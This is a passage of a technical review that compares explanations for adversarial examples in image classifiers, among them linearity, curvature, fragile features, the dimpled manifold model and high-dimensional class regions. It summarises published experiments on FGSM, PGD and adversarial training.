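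### Less linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 to attack an RBF network, whose units respond only near stored points. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits, compared with 89.4% for their maxout network and 99.9% for the linear softmax classifier. Its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. Its confidence can fall below 10% because it computes a separate probability for each class.

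"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes RBF networks as naturally immune to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. Low confidence helps a system that can reject doubtful answers, but the network still gets more than half of the digits wrong. FGSM may also underestimate the error rate, because an RBF network's gradient can change a great deal over a step of 64 gray levels. An iterative attack might find more mistakes.

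Goodfellow and colleagues then tried deeper models with quadratic units, whose outputs depend on squares and products of their inputs. Every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They concluded that linearity makes models easy to train and easy to fool, and hoped that better training methods would remove this tradeoff. The experiment doesn't settle whether nonlinearity protects a network, because a model that fits its training data poorly is not a fair comparison.

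Making a network less linear can also defeat an attack without moving the decision boundary. If the gradient at an image no longer points toward the boundary, FGSM steps in the wrong direction, even if the boundary is close. Researchers call this gradient masking. Galloway and colleagues note that less linear models resist one-step attacks better, but that iterative attacks overcome this resistance.

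Such results are hard to interpret, as a recent attempt shows. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a fixed filter in front of three image classifiers. The filter smooths the image by simulating light-sensitive cells that pass current to their neighbors. With the filter, the classifiers got 56% to 71% of images right under FGSM and 44% to 68% under PGD, the standard iterative attack. Yue and colleagues also report that the decision boundary became highly nonlinear in two-dimensional slices through the input space.

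With noise added to the training images, accuracy rose to between 70% and 79% under FGSM and between 69% and 85% under PGD. Two of the three classifiers did better under PGD than under FGSM, which is a warning sign of gradient masking because PGD is normally the stronger attack. The filter's advantage also disappeared when training let gradients pass through it. Any real gain may come from smoothing away the attacker's changes rather than from a more nonlinear boundary.

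### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. Half of the loss came from the original digits and half from FGSM versions of them, which they recomputed as the network changed. This reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes. Adding random noise of the same size to the training digits barely helped. Two networks trained that way still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples wrong, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

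Researchers wanted a network that stays almost constant around each training example while giving different answers for different examples, which a linear model can't do. But a constant function is linear, with a slope of zero, so a network that reached this goal would be highly nonlinear across the input space and almost perfectly linear near each example. Whether adversarial training makes a network more or less linear can therefore depend on the distance over which researchers measure linearity.

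*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured what adversarial training does close to each image. The researchers first trained ResNet-18 networks normally on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, then briefly on adversarial examples. After the adversarial training, the decision boundaries were flatter and farther from the images. The curvature of the loss, which is how fast its gradient changes as the input moves, also fell sharply.

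The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy when an attack can change each pixel value by up to four gray levels.

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, PGD lowered accuracy far more than FGSM did. Afterward, 20 steps of PGD lowered it by only about four points more than a single step of FGSM, as expected if the loss is nearly linear over that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the network is harder to fool overall but a simple attack now works almost as well as a complex one.

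### Penalizing curvature

Adversarial training changes a network in many ways, so the lower curvature could have been a side effect. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature directly. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss J:

|∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)|².

Here z is a change of length 1 along the sign of the gradient, and h sets how far apart the two points are. If the loss is linear between them, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. The penalty has no term for classifying adversarial examples correctly.

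The experiment compared the three kinds of training on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to eight gray levels.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
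| Wide ResNet, curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The penalty achieved most of the benefit of adversarial training. Gradient masking does not seem to explain this. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients left it at 44.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present the result as evidence against the 2014 hypothesis that networks are "too linear", since reducing curvature improved robustness.

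They also derived how curvature affects the distance to the boundary, by approximating the loss near an image with a quadratic function. Let c be how much the loss must rise before the answer changes, g the length of the gradient of the loss, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss is steepest and most curved in the same direction, the distance to the boundary is

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

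With g = 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. So for a given slope, more curvature brings the boundary closer. In the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the two directions nearly coincided after adversarial training, with an average cosine of 0.90.

The formula also shows why a shallow slope at the image isn't enough to keep the boundary far away. With g = 0.1 and ν = 12, the slope alone puts the boundary at a distance of 10, but the quadratic formula puts it at 0.4, because the loss starts out almost flat and then climbs steeply. Measuring only the gradient would make such a network look safe.

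### Straight and shallow

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalized both problems. For a change δ to the input, the gradient predicts a loss of J(x) + δ·∇J(x). They define γ as the largest gap between the predicted and actual loss for any allowed change. Whatever the attacker does within the allowed range,

|J(x + δ) − J(x)| ≤ |δ·∇J(x)| + γ.

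The first term on the right is the effect of the slope, and the second is the most that bending can add. Their training method adds a multiple of each to the ordinary loss, with both terms evaluated at the change where the prediction is furthest off.

For example, if the loss at an image is 0.1, the slope can add at most 0.2 and bending can add at most 0.1, then no allowed change can raise the loss above 0.4. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so that probability stays above 67% and the model's answer cannot change. If the loss is perfectly linear but the slope can add 5, the inequality no longer guarantees that the answer stays the same.

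On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight gray levels, a network trained this way got 52.8% of images right under the strongest attack that Qin and colleagues used. The same design got 49.8% with adversarial training and 45.5% with the curvature penalty. On ImageNet, with changes of up to four gray levels, the new method got 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. These accuracies matched the best published result for CIFAR-10 in 2019 and exceeded the best for ImageNet. The new method was also about five times faster than adversarial training on ImageNet, because it used two gradient steps to find each change instead of 30. With changes of up to 16 gray levels, every method that Qin and colleagues tested on ImageNet fell below 8%.

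To see how much each penalty mattered, they removed the one on the slope. Accuracy under attack fell from 51.1% to 49.4% in a slightly smaller CIFAR-10 network, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from straightness, but these penalties straighten the loss, which is not the same as straightening the score.

A linear model's loss can be nonlinear even though its score is exactly linear. Suppose the score for the correct class is 2, so the loss is 0.13, and an aligned change lowers the score by 7. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise in loss of 0.83, but the actual rise is 4.88, a gap of about 4.0. If the slope were a hundredth as large, the same change would lower the score by only 0.07, and the gap would be about 0.0003. Penalizing the gap in this model would therefore make the slope shallower without making the score any more linear.

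Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks. If p is the probability of the correct class, the slope term is at most about

√(2γ/p),

plus a correction for the error of a quadratic approximation. With γ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, and ignoring the correction, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.15. A loss that stays straight over the whole allowed range therefore has to be shallow too. Their experiment removed the explicit penalty on the slope, but the other penalty still restrained it.

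These results show that a straight response isn't harmful in itself, but they don't show that straightness alone makes a network robust. All the linear classifiers of 3s and 7s had equally straight scores, yet their error rates under the same FGSM attack ranged from 25% to 99%. The classifiers differed in how steep the score was in directions that should not matter, compared with how clearly it separated the digits. A straight response is safe if it is shallow enough that no small change to the input can close the gap between the scores.

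Shrinking all the scores in proportion would not achieve this, because the gap would shrink along with the slope. The training methods avoid such shrinking because they also keep the ordinary loss, which is low only when the correct class has a clear lead. The network therefore has to reduce its slopes while preserving most of the gap.

Later work used the link between curvature and robustness. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates a limit on a network's curvature from the curvature limits of its layers, then uses that limit to guarantee that no input change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. If no layer can enlarge a change to its input, the network's curvature is at most the sum of the layers' limits. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that units with lower curvature largely prevented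 a common problem in which accuracy on new images under attack declines as adversarial training continues.

### When one-step training collapses

Adversarial training with FGSM relies on a single step to find nearly the most damaging change to the input. This works if the loss is nearly linear over that step, but the training itself can make the loss too curved.

Suppose the correct class leads by 3 at the original image, trails by 1 halfway along the FGSM step and leads by 3 again at the end. Training uses the example at the end of the step, which the network already classifies correctly, so there is little to correct. But an attack that stops halfway still fools the network. By responding nonlinearly along the step, a network can do well on its training task without becoming robust.

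Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight gray levels, a network they trained with FGSM classified 85.2% of unaltered images correctly but none of the images altered by PGD. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the allowed range raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0%. Lengthening the step from eight to ten gray levels raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 16 made it collapse again. Training with seven steps of PGD gave 50.7% and took between five and six times as long.

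Wong and colleagues suggested that random starting points help because they expose the network to changes of many sizes, while plain FGSM always moves each pixel by the full amount. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by training with PGD but forcing every pixel to change by the full eight gray levels. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in size wasn't essential.

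A simpler explanation for why random starts help is that they make the final change shorter on average, and the gradient predicts the effect of a shorter step more accurately. The average length is about that of a plain FGSM step of seven gray levels. Plain FGSM training with a step of that size, stopped before any collapse, gave 45.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.6% for the random start. Random starts stopped working when the allowed change reached ten gray levels, where accuracy under attack fell to zero.

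Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one network during training. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The average cosine between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass, which means the network had become far less linear around its images.

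The same collapse happens with other one-step attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it with a one-step version of DeepFool as well as with FGSM. Qin and colleagues found that training with one or two steps of PGD left accuracy under attack at zero, while four or more steps gave about 46%. The largest gap between the predicted and actual loss was around 10 in the networks that failed and around 0.1 in the others.

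Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a shallow network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters that each detect one small pattern across the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. Even faint noise then switched many of its ReLUs on or off, which changed the gradient. When they set this filter to zero, the average cosine between nearby gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

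Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even when FGSM training used changes of 32 gray levels, but made training about three times slower. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the gap between the predicted and actual loss. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) prevents the collapse by adding noise to the training images, and attributes this to a straighter response. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

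GradAlign makes a network more linear, which helps because it keeps FGSM accurate. Training then uses changes that really do fool the network, and the network learns to resist them. Linearity alone doesn't provide this protection. GradAlign's penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so it would be zero for any two-class linear classifier, including the one that got 99% of its FGSM examples wrong.

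### The linear range after adversarial training

Adversarial training could protect a network by making its response less steep, keeping the response linear over a longer distance, or both. Szymkowiak and colleagues separated these effects by measuring the linear range of adversarially trained encoders.

In one family of ResNet-50 networks, training had capped the Euclidean length of each change to an image, at values from 0.03 to 5. The largest cap corresponds to a typical change of about 3.3 gray levels per pixel value. As the cap increased, the networks became much less sensitive, and their root-mean-square slope in random directions fell by a factor of about 41. But the median distance over which they stayed linear hardly changed. It was 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels at every cap, about the same as in a network with ordinary training.

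When training instead capped the change to each pixel value, the median linear range of a ResNet-50 rose from 0.23 gray levels to 0.46, 0.43 and 0.38 with caps of one, two and four gray levels, but fell to 0.09 with a cap of eight. With a cap of four, it rose from 0.13 to 0.42 in a ConvNeXt-T and from 0.23 to 0.77 in a ViT-S/16. In every case, the range remained shorter than the training cap.

Differences in measurement may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training straightens the loss. The linear range depends on the error as a share of the predicted change, while Moosavi-Dezfooli's and Qin's groups measured curvature and error in absolute terms. If a network's slope and curvature both shrink 41-fold, so does the absolute error, but the linear range stays the same. Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured the encoder's embedding in random directions, whereas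 the other two groups measured the loss, mainly in directions an attacker would choose.

Adversarial training can make a network less linear over longer distances. Without it, the embedding moved at most about 1.6 times as far as the gradients predicted, for changes of around 3.7 gray levels. In the network trained with the largest cap, the embedding moved about 26 times as far as predicted, for changes of around 37 gray levels. This is closer to the network Goodfellow and colleagues wanted, which hardly reacts to small changes but still responds to large ones.

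## Tests of the linear explanation against other explanations

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and the networks tend to give the same wrong answer. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker who doesn't know a system's weights can train a substitute network, make adversarial examples for it, and use them to fool the system.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the linear explanation partly to account for transfer. They combined twelve maxout networks trained on handwritten digits from different random starts. The group misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples made against all twelve networks with changes of 0.25 per pixel, and 87.9% of examples made against just one of them. If each network's mistakes were specific to that network, the other eleven would have outvoted the one under attack.

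### The reference classifier

Similar gradients would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but not why the networks agree on the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that all networks trained by the usual methods resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. This classifier learns nearly the same weights from different parts of the data, so networks that resemble it should make similar mistakes.

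"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. The table shows how often each model gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network.

| Examples counted | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| All that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
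| Only those that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Together, the two rows imply that, of the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% and the RBF network about 29%.

The linear model agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time, a difference the hypothesis predicts. But 54.3% is also high, since picking among nine wrong digits at random would give 11%. The RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier about as often, 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network's own behavior is partly linear. Another possible reason is that some digits look alike. A distorted 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, so any two classifiers might make the same mistake on it. The difference between the linear model and the RBF network is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than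 either percentage alone, although the two percentages come from different sets of examples. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

### Directions that fool several models

For a linear model, one can calculate how many mutually perpendicular directions an attacker could use to cross the decision boundary. Suppose the shortest change that crosses the boundary has length r, and the attacker may make changes of length R. A direction then works if the cosine of its angle with the shortest change is at least r/R. At most (R/r)² such directions can be mutually perpendicular, so an attacker who can go five times as far as necessary has at most 25.

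In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues used this result to search for such directions in networks trained on MNIST digits. They found an average of 44 directions in which a change of length 5 fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. Adversarial examples therefore fill a broad region that the two networks share, and a method based on a linear approximation can find it.

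The result was weaker for convolutional networks, where the search found 15 directions but only about two transferred. A change of length 5 is also more than half the length of a typical digit's image vector, so the experiment doesn't show how many directions work for barely visible changes.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. When they moved digits in an adversarial direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 away, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from where they crossed the first. Adversarially training the second network widened this gap to only 0.63. A change that goes a little past one boundary will therefore usually cross the other too.

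Another of their experiments tests more directly whether networks resemble a linear classifier, because it uses no model to design the attack. They moved each 3 toward the average 7, and each 7 toward the average 3, by a distance of 4. The digits remained easy to read, though some had a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
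| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The fully connected network did almost as badly as the linear model, so it had learned to rely heavily on the same simple difference between the class averages. The convolutional network relied on it less. A similar shift also worked against software that detects malicious Android apps. Changing fewer than ten of 1,000 yes-or-no features lowered accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

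These results support a weaker form of the reference-classifier hypothesis. Networks learn signals that a linear classifier can use, as expected from Frei and colleagues' theorem on clustered data, but they can still behave nonlinearly in other ways.

### Features that predict well but break easily

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives a network such steep slopes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the slopes are steep because they improve accuracy. They use "feature" for any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and fragile if a small deliberate change to the image can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including fragile ones.

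The mathematical example has two classes with bell-shaped distributions of the same shape. The most accurate classifier is linear, and if the features are independent, each weight is proportional to the feature's class average divided by its variance. Suppose one feature averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, much fainter feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The strong feature alone is right about 84% of the time, while the faint one alone is practically never wrong. The formula gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 1,000.

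A typical positive input scores 1 + 100 = 101. Lowering the faint feature by 0.11 reduces the score to −9, which changes the answer to negative. The rod model with a large weight on width is similar, but nothing in the data justified that weight, whereas the large weight here makes the classifier accurate.

They also derive what training against attacks does in this setting. In effect, it replaces each variance v with

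v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the attacker's allowance grows. With λ = 100, the weight on the strong feature barely changes, from 1 to 0.98, but the weight on the faint one falls from 1,000 to about 9.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to build a new training set. They changed each training photograph by a length of at most 0.5, typically about 2.3 gray levels per pixel value, so that the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They labeled the changed photograph with that class. A picture of a dog might carry the label "ship", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

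The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class was always given the same wrong label, so what a person sees in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it got 87.9% right in the first version of the test and 64.4% in the harder one.

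The changes that fooled the original network must therefore have contained information about the classes that is valid for real photographs. This is hard to explain if steep slopes come only from overfitting or random starting weights, because a new network could not learn to recognize ships from changes that reflect only those effects.

Fragile features cause some adversarial examples, but not all. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and that a new network learns nothing useful from. Gabriel Goh also found that traces of the visible features leak into the random-label version of the data and account for a small part of the accuracy of a network trained on it.

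A companion experiment tried to remove the fragile features. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted images kept mainly the features that this robust network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 4.5% accuracy under the same attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. The training data can therefore affect how easily a network is fooled even when the training method stays the same. Adversarial training still did much better, with 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

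Fragile features also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed wrong labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

All of this is compatible with the claim that small effects add up along a steep slope, and it supplies a reason for the slope. But Ilyas and colleagues reject local linearity as a full explanation, partly because less linear classifiers have not proved harder to fool.

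### A boundary that clings to the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* offers a geometric reason for steep slopes. Real images lie on or near a surface that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. The surface is like a flat sheet hanging level in the middle of a room, with photographs of cats and of guacamole scattered across it. In this model, the network's boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamole, rather than separating them with vertical walls.

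Training produces this shape by first moving the boundary close to the sheet, then bending it into shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, which makes training easier. But a picture of a cat then has to move only slightly downward to cross the boundary. The change looks like noise because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction of any real picture of guacamole.

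The researchers plotted both phases in small networks trained on data with one or two dimensions. For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then ran some attacks that could move only along the surface and others that could move only at right angles to it. Attacks at right angles needed changes 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted attacks, while attacks along the surface needed changes several times as large.

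Attacks along the surface would need longer changes even if networks were not especially steep in off-data directions, so this result does not by itself show that they are. If the gradient points in a random direction, the linear rule predicts that attacks confined to k of n dimensions need changes about √(n/k) times as long as unrestricted attacks do. The table compares this prediction with the results.

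| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the surface | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Length of change needed, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Prediction for a random gradient | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was less sensitive to changes along the data surface than it would be if its gradient pointed in a random direction. Adversarial examples leave the surface mainly because almost every direction leads off it. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that training makes a network's slopes especially steep in directions that lead away from the data.

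Another test tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 photographs to a ResNet-50's decision boundary during training. The distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But it was already small at the start, as the theorems on random networks would suggest.

The model is compatible with part of the linear account. Its calculations treat a network as almost linear very close to an image, and its adversarial examples depend on a steep slope there. Over longer distances, though, the boundary has to bend around groups of examples, which a linear classifier's boundary can't do. Transfer remains the model's main open problem.

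Training may not create the steep slopes. Odelia Melamed, one of the model's three proposers, later studied two-layer networks with two other colleagues. In those networks, the slopes away from the data are left over from the random starting weights.

### Regions with too many dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues studied all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, not only those near real images. For the class "cat", these are all possible images, including noise, to which the network gives a cat probability above 90%.

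To sample a region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the samples filled with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of n perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 50 if it is spread evenly over 50.

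The ratio was about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class, and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the region that a network with ordinary training assigned to that class. On ImageNet, it was about 20 for photographs and more than 130,000 for the network's region. CLIP, an image-and-text model, matched a string of gibberish to a region with about as many dimensions as the one it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

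A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a region shaped like an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random among images with n pixel values. The average squared distance from a random image to the region is about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With n = 3,072 and radii chosen to match an ordinary network's region, it falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

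In tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ones that were harder to fool had class regions with fewer dimensions, and random noise had to be changed more to reach them. Even in the most robust networks, these regions had about 250 dimensions each. Samples from a few of the smallest regions in those networks were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

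These are correlations, and the method may produce part of them. Sampling stops as soon as the probability passes 90%. If noise is already close to the region, the samples hardly move and keep the noise's variation in every direction, so a short distance leads to a high measured dimension. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence on correctly classified photographs is typically only 60% to 70%, compared with at least 95% for ordinary networks.

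The linear account also predicts a region with many dimensions. The inputs that a two-class linear classifier confidently assigns to one class all lie on one side of a flat surface, so the region has as many dimensions as the image space. Goodfellow and colleagues had already written in 2014 that most of the input space consists of adversarial examples and meaningless inputs.

But a region of full dimension doesn't have to be close to real images. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for half-black and half-white images also has such regions, yet it has no adversarial examples. So Salvatore and colleagues describe how a fragile network divides up the input space, but they don't explain why its slopes are steep.

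### Several causes side by side

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues varied several suspected causes separately and attacked the resulting networks, mostly with FGSM.

One study tested linearity by training digit classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, reasoning that smaller weights make a network less linear. Stronger decay clearly changed the networks' confidence on adversarial examples, but no setting was consistently more accurate under attack. However, weight decay mainly makes a network's slopes shallower, which doesn't necessarily make the network less linear. Shrinking all of a linear model's weights in proportion would have a similar effect.

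Li and colleagues then replaced softmax with separate logistic outputs, which lowered confidence on adversarial examples. Accuracy was better under changes of less than about 0.1 per pixel but worse under larger ones. When they also replaced the linear last layer with units that respond to the distance from stored patterns, accuracy under strong attacks was clearly higher, and confidence fell as the attack grew. They conclude that linearity and softmax do more harm together than separately. However, testing with FGSM alone can't rule out gradient masking, which distance-based units are likely to cause.

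Their test of class geometry held the network design constant and changed the task. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort images into 11 classes, with 1,000 training images per class, in three ways:

- by photo-editing style, where pictures of different scenes in one style differ more than the same scene in two styles
- by content, using ordinary ImageNet classes
- by brightness, where each class consists of random pixels from one narrow band of gray levels

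The style classifier was the easiest to fool and the brightness classifier the hardest. This order matches the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. A linear rule can also solve the brightness task robustly. Each brightness band is about 23 gray levels wide, so moving an image's average brightness from the middle of a band to its edge takes about 12 gray levels.

Li and colleagues think geometry is the more direct cause and that linearity and softmax make the problem worse, especially by raising confidence. However, the three tasks differ in more than distances, since editing styles depend on subtler cues than brightness does. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and used training to control the ratio of distances inside each hidden layer. These networks lost accuracy more slowly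 under FGSM and random noise than an ordinarily trained network. This supports the role of geometry, but the experiment did not compare geometry with linearity.

### Where the predictions differ

Of these explanations, only the linear one predicts that making a network less linear should in itself make it harder to fool, and experiments have mostly contradicted this. Experiments have better supported its prediction that networks make the same mistakes as a linear classifier, at least for fully connected networks that classify digits.

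Under the fragile-features account, two models should share adversarial examples if they use the same fragile features, whether or not those features are linear. Tramèr and colleagues illustrated this with a dataset built from images of 3s and 7s. On the original images, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels in the center of each image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

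Tramèr and colleagues tested a linear and a quadratic model on an artificial dataset in which the product of two pixels predicts the digit perfectly. Neither pixel predicts the digit by itself, so the linear model ignored them, while the quadratic model learned to use their product. Both models were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples for one no longer fooled the other. The quadratic model's weakness came from a feature that a linear classifier can't use, so a fragile feature doesn't have to be linear. The paper leaves open whether any real data behave this way.

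The dimpled manifold model is a competing explanation for the fragile-features experiment. In this model, an attack moves a cat image from just above the boundary to just below it, and the image is relabeled "guacamole". Guacamole images move up across the boundary and are relabeled "cat". A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary between the two shifted groups, roughly where the original boundary was. It will then classify many ordinary cats correctly without having learned any feature of guacamole. The researchers consider the two explanations compatible and report no experiment that would distinguish between them.

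The explanations also differ on what adversarial training does. If fragile features are the cause, it should make the network rely on different features. In the dimpled manifold model, it deepens the dimples near the training images but changes the boundary little overall. Salvatore and colleagues expect it to make the whole region for each class lose dimensions.

Their measurements count against the idea that only the dimples change. They began their searches at random noise, far from any photograph, and still found that the regions of the most robust networks had less than a tenth as many dimensions as those of an ordinary network. The 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks, which could account for some of this difference. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the number of dimensions, so we don't yet know whether such training would make a network harder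 to fool.
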